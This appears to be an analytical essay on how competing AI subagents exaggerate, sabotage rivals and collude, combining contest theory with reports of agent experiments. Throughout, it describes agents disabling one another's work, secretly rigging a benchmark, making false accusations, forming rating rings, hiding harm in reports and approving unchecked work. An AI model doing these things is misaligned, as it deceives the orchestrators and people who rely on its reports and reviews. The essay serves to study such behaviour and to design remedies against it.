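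The threat of removal also made agents less candid. Without it, GPT-5.1 mentioned risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme, but under pressure it did so only 43 percent of the time. The measure is a crude search for words such as "risky" and "offensive." Still, when three models advised a client under the same pressure instead of investing for themselves, they mentioned harm 13 percentage points more often on average, though they also recommended harmful memes 9 points more often. An agent's stake in its own survival therefore seems to affect what it admits more than what it chooses, and an orchestrator that threatens its subagents may get less informative reports.

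### Rivals in the same market

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament that put all ten models into one market, where each could see the others' karma. The models chose harmful memes 46 percent of the time on average, compared with 43 percent when alone without pressure and 58 percent when alone under threat of removal. Six models chose harmful memes more often than they had alone, and four less often. The tournament also penalized agents for posting in the same community at once, so the comparison is rough, but rivals seem to have mattered less than the threat of removal. Agents behind in the standings chose harmful memes about as often as those ahead.

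The less harmful agents generally did better. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the first three places and chose harmful memes 22 to 23 percent of the time. Two Gemma models, at 88 and 92 percent, came last. But the order in the middle was less consistent, with Mistral Large in fourth place at 50 percent, ahead of two models at 29 percent.

The rules of the market largely explain this. If b is a meme's basic appeal, a post in the right community earned 6b karma. The platform removed 30 percent of harmful posts, and each removal lost the agent 4b. The expected return on a harmful post was therefore:

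0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

A good harmless meme earned 6b. Harmful memes had a slightly higher b on average, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The researchers calculated that a harmful meme would be the better choice in a typical event only if the platform removed fewer than about 9 percent of them. The tournament is evidence that misconduct loses when the rules punish it often enough, not that competition favors good conduct.

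The agents chose a harmful meme in 63 percent of rounds that followed a removal, compared with 35 percent of other rounds. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal doesn't deter agents, but the agents that lose the most posts are mainly those that keep choosing harmful memes, so the gap would appear even if removal had no effect. A better test raised the stated chance of removal from 30 to 50 percent for three models. Harmful choices didn't fall, which suggests that a penalty can make misconduct unprofitable without stopping it.

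### Whether aggression wins

Other settings reward misconduct. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between bids. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), pairs of agents debated a range of topics, and in some debates one agent was told to be toxic. The toxic agent won significantly more often than its civil opponent. If that advantage holds with other judges, subagents could learn to be aggressive even without any threat of removal.

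Aggression is riskier when the people or agents it offends have a vote. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), language models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven players with hidden identities talk in pairs, make speeches to the group and vote one player out, repeating this until two are left. The five eliminated players then choose the winner. Murphy points out that an aggressive player may survive the early votes but alienate the players who decide the last one.

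The 999 games involved 49 models, including some released in 2026. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45 percent, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer, even though the names were hidden. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and too small to detect for Anthropic's. Subagents that vote on one another's patches might show a similar preference.

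The published excerpts from one of Murphy's games include a clear case of escalation. In the third round, a player that had received three votes in the previous round accused two rivals of forming a voting bloc because they were using nearly identical phrases. The accusation had some basis, since one of the rivals had just said publicly that the two had "explicitly aligned" on what to penalize. That rival dismissed the accusation as paranoia, and both rivals and a third player voted the accuser out. One of the accused players went on to win the game. Murphy didn't measure how often players attacked one another, and calls the game low-stakes because winning brought no explicit reward.

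## Sabotage: lowering a rival instead of raising oneself

When a judge ranks two agents, taking a point off the rival's score helps an agent as much as adding a point to its own. Suppose the subagents fixing the logout bug share a workspace, and C wants A to lose. C could edit A's files so that the patch fails. It could keep quiet about a fault it noticed in A's test setup. If the orchestrator asked C to review A's patch, C could give it a 3 when it deserves an 8. Or C could tell the orchestrator that A had faked its results.

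Damaging A's files or withholding help makes A's patch worse, but underrating or accusing A doesn't change the patch, so a fair review could still undo the harm.

Withholding help is probably the hardest form of sabotage to detect. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) cites a report that Microsoft employees kept information from colleagues when the company ranked them against one another. It also cites a survey in which Australian employees helped each other less if their pay depended on relative performance. A subagent could do the same without any hostility, because sharing its findings uses tokens that it could use on its own patch.

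Chowdhury and Gürtler use the word sabotage only for deliberate acts that the saboteur expects to gain from, which excludes accidents and pure spite. Accurate criticism is harder to classify, because it too can lower a rival's score. They treat exposing a politician's lies as a useful kind of sabotage. It seems clearer to call criticism sabotage only if it pushes a score below what the work deserves, since accurate criticism helps the judge.

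### Adding sabotage to the contest

Much of the economic theory of sabotage comes from *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989). Lazear found that when workers' rewards depend on comparisons with each other, smaller pay differences give them less reason to hurt each other's output. Personnel managers had often argued for similar pay on the grounds that it reduces disharmony, but Lazear thought this was not obvious because the best workers might resent it.

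In the two-agent contest, let each agent also destroy x points of its rival's work, which takes x²/2 units of effort, the same as x points of its own work. A's lead over B is then:

(q_A − x_B) − (q_B − x_A) = (q_A + x_A) − (q_B + x_B)

A's sabotage enters the formula in the same way as A's work. Each agent therefore adds sabotage until its marginal cost, x, equals the gain from one more point:

D·g(0) = x, so x ≈ 1

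The condition for work hasn't changed, so each agent still does about 1 point of work, and its rival destroys all of it. The patch the orchestrator merges is no better than if neither agent had worked. Each agent's expected payoff falls from 4.5 to about 4. As with presentation, neither agent can gain if it alone stops sabotaging.

If the agents can lower each other's scores but can't damage each other's patches, the result is less serious. Both patches keep their point of work, and the ranking stays the same, as it does when both agents exaggerate equally.

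Doubling the prize gap to 20 doubles the work and the sabotage to 2 points each, so the orchestrator still gains nothing from the larger prize. Under a pass mark, A's sabotage x would be zero, because A's payoff doesn't depend on B's score. An orchestrator can remove the motive for sabotage by rewarding every patch that passes, but the motive returns if it then picks the best one.

### More rivals and obvious targets

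Adding rivals weakens the motive for sabotage because they share the gain. If C breaks one of ten competing patches, the victim's lost chance of winning is split among the nine remaining agents, so C gets only a ninth of it. Work on C's own patch improves its position against all nine rivals. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace this argument to the economist Kai Konrad.

The table applies it to the running example, with one prize of 10 and equally capable agents. It assumes that the effort an agent spends on sabotage depends on the total number of points the agent destroys, regardless of which rivals it attacks.

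| Number of agents | Work per agent | Sabotage per agent | Work that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The protection depends on that assumption. If an agent could attack each rival separately for x²/2 units of effort, each attack would be small, but together they would again add up to all of the victim's work. This may describe software agents better, since they can repeat a small act many times with little effort. An attack that hits every rival at once, such as breaking a test server that only the others use, also avoids the problem of sharing the gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an experiment with that kind of sabotage in which the number of contestants made no difference.

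Having more competitors also does little to protect an obvious front-runner from sabotage. Suppose A's patch is 2 points better than B's and C's. With the usual noise, A wins about 55 percent of the time. B and C each have only A to worry about, so both attack A. If each takes a point off A's score, A loses its lead and wins only a third of the time.

Chowdhury and Gürtler describe studies of people in which higher-ranked judo fighters faced more obstructive tactics, and players who led before the last round of a laboratory contest suffered more sabotage. Players who expected to be sabotaged for leading worked less in the early rounds. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, warn that sabotage in a winner-take-all contest can even out contestants' chances of winning and make the best one hard to identify. An orchestrator that runs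 such a contest to find the best patch might then fail to find it.

The targets change if the contest punishes only the agent in last place. Each agent then gains most by making sure someone else finishes last, so the weakest rival becomes the natural target. The removal votes in the Hunger Game Debate had rules like this.

### Sabotage among people

People who sabotage colleagues usually hide it, so much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) had 336 students play in groups of four for 30 rounds. One student in each group set the pay, offering either the same amount to everyone or a larger prize to whoever produced most, and earned more when total output was higher. The other three each chose how much effort to put into their own output and how much to put into sabotage, which reduced the output of both rivals at once.

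Under equal pay, students chose 24.9 units of effort and 5.7 units of sabotage on average. In contests, they chose 37.9 units of effort and 11.0 of sabotage. Effort rose by about half, but sabotage almost doubled, and average output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0.

Effort and sabotage both increased with the prize gap, as Lazear's theory predicts, but less steeply than predicted. An extra 100 points of prize money added about 11 units of effort, compared with a predicted 29, and 4 units of sabotage, compared with a predicted 8. Because effort fell further short of the prediction than sabotage did, output rose by only about 3 units, a quarter of the predicted gain.

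The sabotage under equal pay brought no financial gain. In another experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, people on a fixed wage sabotaged one another when they could see how they ranked. An absolute standard removes the financial motive, but people may still care about rank for its own sake. Whether a language model would care about rank is a separate question.

Two changes reduced sabotage. Most groups saw neutral instructions in which players chose two numbers. When Harbring and Irlenbusch instead described an employer and employees and called the destructive choice "sabotage," its average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. They changed the setting and the word together, so the word alone may not explain the drop. Letting all four players exchange messages lowered sabotage to 4.4 and more than doubled output, partly because these groups more often settled on equal pay. The benefits of communication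 disappeared in the last round, when players had no future cooperation to protect.

Competitors can sabotage a rival less visibly by underrating the rival's work. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, which both of these works describe, competitors judged one another's output and reported less than their rivals had produced. The prospect of unfair ratings discouraged people from working.

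The largest study of such ratings uses data from Threadless, a website where designers compete to have their T-shirt designs printed. Members rate each design anonymously from zero to five stars, and designers can rate the entries competing with their own that week. In *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024) analyzed 38 million ratings over ten years. They compared each person's ratings in weeks when that person had entered a design with the same person's ratings in other weeks. They also compared the ratings that competitors and other designers gave the same design.

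On average, competitors were slightly generous to one another, and were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give zero stars than when they weren't competing. But the most skilled designers were up to 6 points more likely to give zero stars to other highly skilled designers. This fits the theory of shared gains fairly well. An average contest had 407 entries, so most designers gained almost nothing by marking down any one of them, whereas a leading designer had only a few serious rivals.

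In 2005, Threadless doubled the prize for a winning design from $500 to $1,000 without warning. Over the next six months, the average rating from designers who weren't competing rose from 1.18 to 1.39 stars, which suggests that the designs got better. Before the change, competing had made designers 3.7 percentage points less likely to give a zero-star rating. Afterward, that effect shrank by 2.2 points, to about 1.5. The larger prize made competitors less generous, but on average they were still no harsher than designers who weren't competing.

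Even a modest amount of sabotage can decide a close contest. Riedl and colleagues estimate that without it, a different design would have come first in 12 percent of contests, and in 25 percent of close ones. Self-promotion was far more common. Three-quarters of designers rated their own entry, and 97 percent of those ratings were five stars, but removing self-promotion would have changed the winner in only 1.4 percent of contests. Each designer could rate their own entry only once, and because nearly all who did gave it five stars, the ratings largely canceled out.

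### What AI agents have done

In another version of the point-sharing game by Ramamoorthy and colleagues, a model could choose 5 points for itself and 7 for the peer, 4 and 2, 1 and −1, or −3 and −5. The last three each give the model a 2-point lead. The best winning choice is 4 and 2, because the other two lower both scores without increasing the lead.

The eight models behaved quite differently across the versions of the game:

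| Model | Behavior |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Moved to options that cost the peer heavily, even at a loss to itself |
| Qwen3 30B | In one conversation, gave up 4 points to lower the peer's score |
| GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Adjusted to the peer's choices, weighing their own points against the lead |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | Chose 4 and 2 on every turn of the version above |
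| Mistral Small 3.2 | Also reliably chose 4 and 2 in that version, citing fairness |
| Grok 3 mini | Put its own total first |

Qwen's choice is the clearest example of spite. Qwen switched from 5 points to 1 after its peer made an aggressive move, although it could have had the same lead with 4. The choice of 4 and 2 is ambiguous. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe it as cooperative when Mistral made it, but as a way to maximize relative advantage when Claude and DeepSeek did.

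Each model played the game against a fictional peer, whose choices the researchers supplied. The researchers also gave the models questionnaires about envy, but the answers poorly predicted how the models behaved. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that GPT-5-mini was more intelligent and proposed exploiting GPT-5-mini's weaknesses, yet in the game it mostly responded to the payoffs.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew at first about the others. Over four hours, with every model tested, the agents came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began disabling one another's work and protecting their own.

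Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, although in some of these one agent had first shut the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. In many of the truces, the agents realized that their instructions conflicted, removed the harmful code they had written, and asked a human to intervene.

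No judge compared the three versions, so the agents weren't competing for approval. The experiment shows that agents can, without being asked, sabotage one another when another agent's work keeps them from following their own instructions. An orchestrator might create the same conflict by telling each subagent to get its own patch merged instead of asking all of them to find the best fix.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the conflict by agreeing to a contest that compared how fast the program ran in each language, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust had privately looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. A contest with a measurable result can evidently replace sabotage, but it also gives each agent a reason to influence the choice of measure.

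False accusations can work too. In *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, Tekofsky describes a game from the AI Village, a project in which a dozen agents from different developers share a group chat. The agents built a computer game together, and each morning every agent secretly rolled a die. Any agent that rolled a 1 spent the day trying to slip a reference to eggs into the computer game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day to vote out a suspect.

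GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems had made it quiet, and the others became suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script that GPT-5 had written. The vote against GPT-5 was unanimous, and GPT-5 apologized. The rules gave DeepSeek a reason to look for saboteurs, so its claim may have been an honest mistake. The vote still shows that a group of agents may accept an accusation on very weak evidence. Clumsy work by older models also looked like sabotage to the more capable ones, so an agent could be falsely accused for making mistakes.

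### Whether agents would do it for a judge's approval

None of these experiments shows an agent sabotaging a rival for a judge's approval without prompting. Ramamoorthy and colleagues told models whether they were ahead or behind. Anthropic gave its agents incompatible instructions, and the AI Village rolled dice to assign the role of saboteur. The Hunger Game Debate comes closer, but its agents rarely attacked one another without the one-winner prompt.

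This is a strong objection to any claim that subagents in today's coding products routinely sabotage each other. Those subagents often don't know they have rivals, and many can't reach their rivals' work. The objection is weaker for systems in which subagents can reach rivals' work, because none of these experiments combined a judge that picks one winner, access to rivals' files and a prompt that didn't mention competition.

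Such an experiment would be easy to run. Three subagents would work on one bug in a shared workspace, and a judge would either merge only the best patch or accept every patch that passed the tests. The agents would know the rule, but the prompt wouldn't mention rivals to beat or punishment for losing. Accidental collisions should be about equally common under both rules, so if agents damaged more of one another's work or shared fewer useful findings when only the best patch could win, the ranking would be the likely cause.

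Researchers could also copy the comparison from Threadless and have each subagent rate the same patches twice, once while its own patch is competing and once while it isn't. Lower ratings for close rivals while its own patch is competing would be direct evidence of sabotage.

### Making sabotage harder or less useful

Separate workspaces make it harder for an agent to damage a rival's files. Lazear proposed separating competing workers for the same reason, since it is harder to interfere with someone in another building. If separation raises the effort of sabotage in the two-agent example from x²/2 to 5x², each agent destroys only about 0.1 points of its rival's work, leaving 0.9 points intact. Some evidence from judo suggests that sabotage increases when it is penalized less. After a 2009 rule change let fighters commit one obstructive act without a penalty, such acts became more common.

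Separation also stops agents from helping each other. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents built a game in a shared codebase. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted, so separation may not always be necessary when agents share a goal.

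A smaller prize gap, the remedy that Lazear recommended, reduces work as well as sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes twice as much effort as work. With a prize gap of 10, each agent does 1 point of work and loses half a point to its rival. Halving the gap halves both, so the work left after sabotage falls from 0.5 to 0.25 points. In the experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, output also tended to be slightly higher with larger gaps. Narrowing the gap is therefore most useful where sabotage is about as easy as work, or where sabotage harms something besides the patches, such as a shared database. Rewarding each agent for its marginal credit, the team's result minus what it would have been without that agent, doesn't reliably remove the motive for sabotage, because an agent's marginal credit rises when its substitute fails.

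Another option is to compare the patches with something that no contestant can affect. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model in which a firm considers outside candidates for a promotion if its own employees perform poorly. Employees can outperform an outsider but can't sabotage one, so they have more reason to work. An orchestrator could likewise choose the existing code, or a patch from an isolated agent, if the competing patches are bad.

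Raters who aren't competing gain nothing by underrating others' work. The orchestrator could ask a subagent that is working on a different bug to review the logout patches, much as Riedl and colleagues used designers without an entry that week as a neutral standard. This would also make it harder for competitors to form a ring that praises its members and marks down everyone else. It wouldn't protect A's files, and a neutral reviewer could still believe a false accusation.

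Hiding interim scores makes the front-runner harder to identify. In one of the laboratory studies that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, people worked harder in the early rounds when they couldn't see who was ahead. Hiding scores would help less with subagents that can read each other's patches and judge the quality themselves.

Letting the victims punish saboteurs is riskier. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite experiments in which the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage, but also one in which people retaliated in turn and the damage grew. The agents in Anthropic's conflict over programming languages often retaliated in turn too. The orchestrator could instead log every file change and disqualify any agent that damaged a rival's work. It would have to rely on the log rather than on the victim's complaint, because otherwise C could remove A from the contest just by accusing it.

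## Collusion: agents that agree to approve each other or to slacken

Exaggeration and sabotage leave both competing subagents worse off, so they have a reason to make an agreement. The agreement is collusion if it works against the judge's aim. Subagents A and B might agree to praise each other's patches, or they might both submit the first patch that runs and let luck decide which one the orchestrator merges. In the second case, they get the same approval for less work. A promise to leave each other's files alone isn't collusion, because the orchestrator gets better patches from it.

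Agents can agree explicitly, by stating the arrangement in messages, or coordinate tacitly, with each choosing what it expects the others to choose. Copies of one model can also behave alike without taking each other into account, so if three copies all end their reports with "fully verified," that is no evidence of an arrangement.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that people had answered in an earlier experiment. Some prompts only asked for a choice, while others asked the model to match an unseen partner. When only asked to choose, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. Their lead shrank when the goal was to match, and people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions. Models from the same family matched more often because their answers varied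 less, and longer reasoning did not help. Much of the agreement between models therefore seems to come from their similarity rather than from anticipating a partner. Changing the reward for matching would help separate the two, since agreement that comes only from similarity shouldn't change with the reward.

### Why agreeing pays and why agreements fail

In the two-agent contest with a prize gap of 10, suppose both agents can work, exaggerate and sabotage. Each does about 1 point of work, adds 2 points of presentation and destroys 1 point of its rival's work. These efforts reduce its expected payoff by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, from 5 to about 3.0. If both agree to do nothing, each still wins half the time and expects 5.

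If A breaks the agreement while B keeps it, A does best by putting about 0.75 points into work, 0.75 into sabotage and 1.5 into presentation. A then wins 77 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of about 6.6, while B's is 2.3. B has the same incentive to break the agreement, so in a single contest it fails and both end up with 3.0.

Repetition can rescue it. Suppose the same two agents meet in one contest after another, and that after any breach they compete for good. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next contest relative to the current one, which is lower if the two may not meet again. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if:

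5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6.61 + 3.01·δ/(1 − δ)

This gives δ ≥ (6.61 − 5)/(6.61 − 3.01), or about 0.45.

The orchestrator gets no useful work under this agreement or under full competition, where sabotage cancels the work. It would gain if the agents agreed to give up only sabotage and presentation, because each would still do 1 point of work. Each agent could then expect about 4.5, but the agents would do better still by agreeing not to work.

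Agents that praise each other improve their chances of winning only by lowering the chances of agents outside the deal. If there are only two contestants and each adds a point to the other's score, their chances don't change. If A, B and C have equally good patches, and A and B each add a point to the other's score, A and B's chances rise from 33 to 38 percent each, and C's falls to 24 percent. But A would win 44 percent of the time if it accepted B's point and gave nothing back. If B would retaliate by never praising A again, and A would do the same to B, the deal holds as long as δ, the weight each agent gives the next round relative to the current one, is at least about 0.55.

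*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) derives the same temptation in a model of human reviewers at scientific conferences who meet online and agree to score each other's papers generously. Writing a generous review takes effort and risks punishment, while the benefit depends on the partner's review. In a single exchange, each reviewer therefore always does better by reviewing honestly, however much an acceptance is worth, and partners who foresee this never make the deal.

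If the agents expect to meet again, the deal can hold when δ is at least what an agent loses by doing the favor divided by what it gains from receiving one. Xing and Brian argue that language models make such deals easier to sustain because they reduce the effort of writing a convincing review. A subagent that only has to return a number needs almost no effort, so it loses mainly by helping a rival.

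### What makes agreements easier or harder for AI agents

A subagent that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones can't retaliate, so δ is effectively zero and the agreement to do nothing fails. Even with memory, a breach can be hard to notice, and the figure of 0.45 holds only if B notices immediately. If B sees only who won, it needs many contests to distinguish a partner that wins 77 percent of the time from one that wins 50 percent.

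More rivals also make agreements harder to keep. With ten equal agents and one prize of 10, each agent's expected payoff is 1 if nobody works, about 0.55 if everyone competes, and about 2.2 if it alone breaks the agreement. The δ needed to sustain the agreement rises to about 0.72. Some evidence from AI agents that set prices supports this. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports earlier research in which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily, and differences in model size did not end it.

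Shared weights might make agreements easier to keep. If two copies of a model always made the same choice, neither could break the agreement alone and get the payoff of 6.6. But subagents usually read different material and have different histories, so their choices won't always match.

*Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments* (Sutter and Strassmair, 2007) describes a two-person contest in which people who could exchange messages beforehand chose about a quarter as much effort as people who could not. The contest comes from Harbring's *The effect of communication in incentive systems* (2006), which also reports that contestants tended to cheat on each other when their communication was limited.

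Sutter and Strassmair's own experiment had 408 students compete in teams of three. Messages within a team raised effort, while messages between rival teams lowered it. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, messages more than doubled output, but there the person who set the pay took part in the conversation. Messages between agents may be less risky when the orchestrator can read and answer them.

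*Colosseum* (2026) tested private messages between language-model agents meant to cooperate as a group. Giving two of them a secret channel changed what they wrote and how they acted, even though no one suggested that they collude. Cahyono describes the result as coalitions that gain at the team's expense.

### Rings that rate their own members and their rivals

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences in which every agent is both an author and a reviewer. Four reviewers score each paper, and the 27 percent of papers with the highest average scores are accepted. A reviewer can sabotage a competitor by scoring its paper two levels too low, or collude with an ally by giving its paper the top score. Each dishonest review has a 1 percent chance of being audited, and a reviewer caught this way can't submit papers for two rounds. In most of the 6,660 simulated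 conferences, the agents were simple programs that calculated which choice would get them the most acceptances.

Collusion mainly changed which papers were accepted. Every 1 percent of reviews that were collusive changed 4.4 percent of the accepted list, compared with 0.7 percent for sabotage. Sabotage mainly made the scores less informative, lowering their correlation with quality by 0.20, while collusion left the correlation almost unchanged.

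Belonging to a ring also makes sabotage more rewarding. Pushing out an accepted paper frees a place, but the saboteur can't choose who gets it. If 50 rejected papers are equally likely to move up and one is the saboteur's, its expected gain is 1/50 of an acceptance. If the saboteur belongs to a ring of five agents, each with one paper among the 50, and counts its allies' acceptances as its own, its expected gain rises to 5/50 at the same risk of an audit. In general, a ring of k such members makes each act of sabotage worth k times as much to the saboteur.

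A ring can raise a member's score only if an ally reviews the member's paper. If R reviewers are drawn at random from the N − 1 other agents, m of whom are allies, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is E = Rm/(N − 1), and the chance of at least one lies between 1 − e^(−E) and E. For a ring of 20 among 10,000 agents, with four reviewers per paper, E is 4 × 19/9,999, or about 0.0076, so allies review fewer than one in a hundred of the ring's papers. When an ally did review a paper, the ally's score changed the decision only about 31 percent of the time. The ring got 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through collusion.

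Letting reviewers bid for papers removes this protection. Suppose m allies bid on a paper, and the organizers grant each bid with probability π before filling the remaining places at random. The chance that an ally reviews the paper is then at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however large the pool is. For the ring of 20, that chance is at least 86 percent when π is 10 percent. When π was 30 percent, collusion got 71 percent of the ring's papers accepted. Another 27 percent or so would probably have been accepted anyway, so very few were rejected.

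Groups of subagents are too small for random assignment to reliably keep allies from reviewing each other's work. If A, B and C all review one another's patches, any ally of A is certain to review A's patch. With ten subagents and two random reviewers per patch, a single ally of the patch's author has a 22 percent chance of being picked.

Rings did more damage as they grew. When each agent in a pool of 100 could have at most five allies, the total value of the accepted papers fell by 0.6 percent. Without a limit, each agent allied itself with about half the pool, and the value fell by 35 percent. Small rings did not always benefit their members. When rings of 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 agents competed in one pool, members of the three smallest rings had fewer papers accepted than they would have had if nobody had colluded.

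Reviewers sabotaged 10 percent of the time when everyone could submit the same number of papers, but 61 percent of the time when agents with higher past scores could submit more. An orchestrator that gives more work to its highest-rated subagents might create the same incentive to sabotage.

Li and colleagues then replaced the programs with language models in 90 smaller conferences of 50 agents each. The conferences where collusion was possible usually had two rings of five agents. In the prompts, the researchers explained the payoffs, offered dishonest scores as an option, and told ring members that they belonged to an informal alliance.

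| Share of chances in which reviewers sabotaged a rival | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers outside the rings | 12–20% | 11–13% |
| Ring members told to count the whole ring's acceptances | 75–80% | 30–32% |
| Ring members told to count only their own | 39% | 26% |

Ring members told to count only their own papers gain no more from sabotage than outsiders do, yet 44 percent of the gap between members and outsiders remained for DeepSeek and 71 percent for Qwen. The calculating programs showed no such gap under the same instruction. Li and colleagues see this as a bias in favor of one's own group, which earlier research had also found in language models. But the word "alliance" may itself have suggested loyalty, and the experiment did not try other wordings. It also shows only what models do once someone has put them in a ring and offered them the choice.

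Rings clearly increased sabotage in these games, but there is no good evidence that sabotage made the accepted papers worse. In the DeepSeek conferences that allowed sabotage but not collusion, the accepted papers were worth 8 to 15 percent more than in the honest ones. This may be because authors held back less. The share of decisions in which they chose to submit nothing fell from 13 to 7 percent under one submission rule and from 28 to 16 percent under the other.

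### Approving work that nobody has checked

Agents can also come to approve each other's work without planning to. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), two agents did separate tasks and then checked each other's work, over ten episodes. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But the logs ran to thousands of characters, and the agents could exchange only about 1,000, so the rule always required them to reject. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reused the game and reports that, across ten models, both agents accepted in the same episode at least once in 93.6 percent of runs.

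The reward largely explains this. An agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of its partner's work. The model that Luo and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-27B, did its tasks correctly about 87 percent of the time, so blindly accepting earned 8.7 points on average and blindly rejecting earned 1.3. Accepting earns more on average whatever the partner does, so neither agent has to trust the other, as it would have to in a contest. The incentive to accept also grows as agents get better at their tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did the most tasks correctly, and both agents in its pairs accepted in 82 percent of episodes. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B was nearly as accurate as Qwen and both agents in its pairs accepted in only 14 percent.

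In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log.

This may not be collusion. The agents could satisfy the rule only by always rejecting, their work was usually correct, and most pairs never made a deal (in Cahyono's later runs of the game, only 9 of 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement). Still, an operator who saw two acceptances would wrongly believe that each agent had read the other's log.

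Cahyono used a shorter version of the game, with only code-checking tasks, to find out what keeps mutual approval going. The experiment saved each pair's history after the second episode in which both agents accepted, then resumed it with one change. It included 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterward.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
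|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped and both agents' memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In pairs that had never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted. So the reward started the mutual approval, and the agents' memory kept it going after the reward had stopped. The 10-point penalty was a fairly weak test because it only just reversed the incentive. If the partner is right 87 percent of the time, the penalty makes accepting worth −1.3 points and rejecting 1.3. The experiment also left out pairs that were slow to start accepting, and those pairs might have stopped more easily.

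The agents did not cooperate in wider misconduct. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the agents did not cover for their partner in any of the 60 answers. When the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favor, the agent accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. This looks more like a belief that summaries are good enough than like loyalty.

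### How well the remedies work

An agreement to slacken benefits the agents only if the orchestrator awards the full prize no matter how poor the work is. If it merges nothing when every patch is bad, two agents that do nothing have an expected payoff of 0 instead of 5. To apply this rule, the orchestrator must be able to recognize a bad patch, but it doesn't need to tell which of two good patches is better.

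Replacing one partner did not reliably end mutual approval. When Cahyono replaced one agent and stopped the reward, the new agent always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward still running, mutual approval returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini. When both agents were new, it developed in only 2 of 15 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 4 of 15 with Gemini. DeepSeek pairs developed it in every run, whether one or both agents were new. Mutual approval also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent used a different model. Starting with two new agents is therefore safer than replacing one.

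Letting the agents send complete logs made the rule possible to follow, and this worked immediately. Agents that had been approving each other then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents to follow the rule when rejecting was still the only way to satisfy it. The training reward was 1 for a correct verdict based on the complete log, 0 for rejecting without the log, and −1 for accepting without it. Mutual acceptance fell from 65 to 1 percent of episodes, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. When the trained agents received the full log, they accepted about as often as before. A trained agent paired with an untrained partner accepted without the log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts.

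Penalizing agents only for accepting wrong work would be less reliable. If an agent's partner is right 87 percent of the time, the extra penalty would have to be more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict to make rejecting the better choice. Luo and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but it requires a program that can check whether the evidence arrived, and they tested it on only one model.

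Where agents rate their competitors, random assignment makes it less likely that allies review each other. In Xing and Brian's simulation, it cut the chance that a determined colluder would get the partner's paper from 67 to 31 percent, while keeping 97 percent of the match between papers and reviewers' expertise. Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to detect when a partner has broken their agreement, because a partner who didn't review the paper may have bid for it and been unlucky. At 31 percent, partners who kept the agreement would have such long runs of bad luck that any rule lenient enough to spare them would also let those who broke it profit. The exact figures depend on assumed payoffs. An orchestrator could get a similar effect by not telling subagents who rated them or what scores they received.

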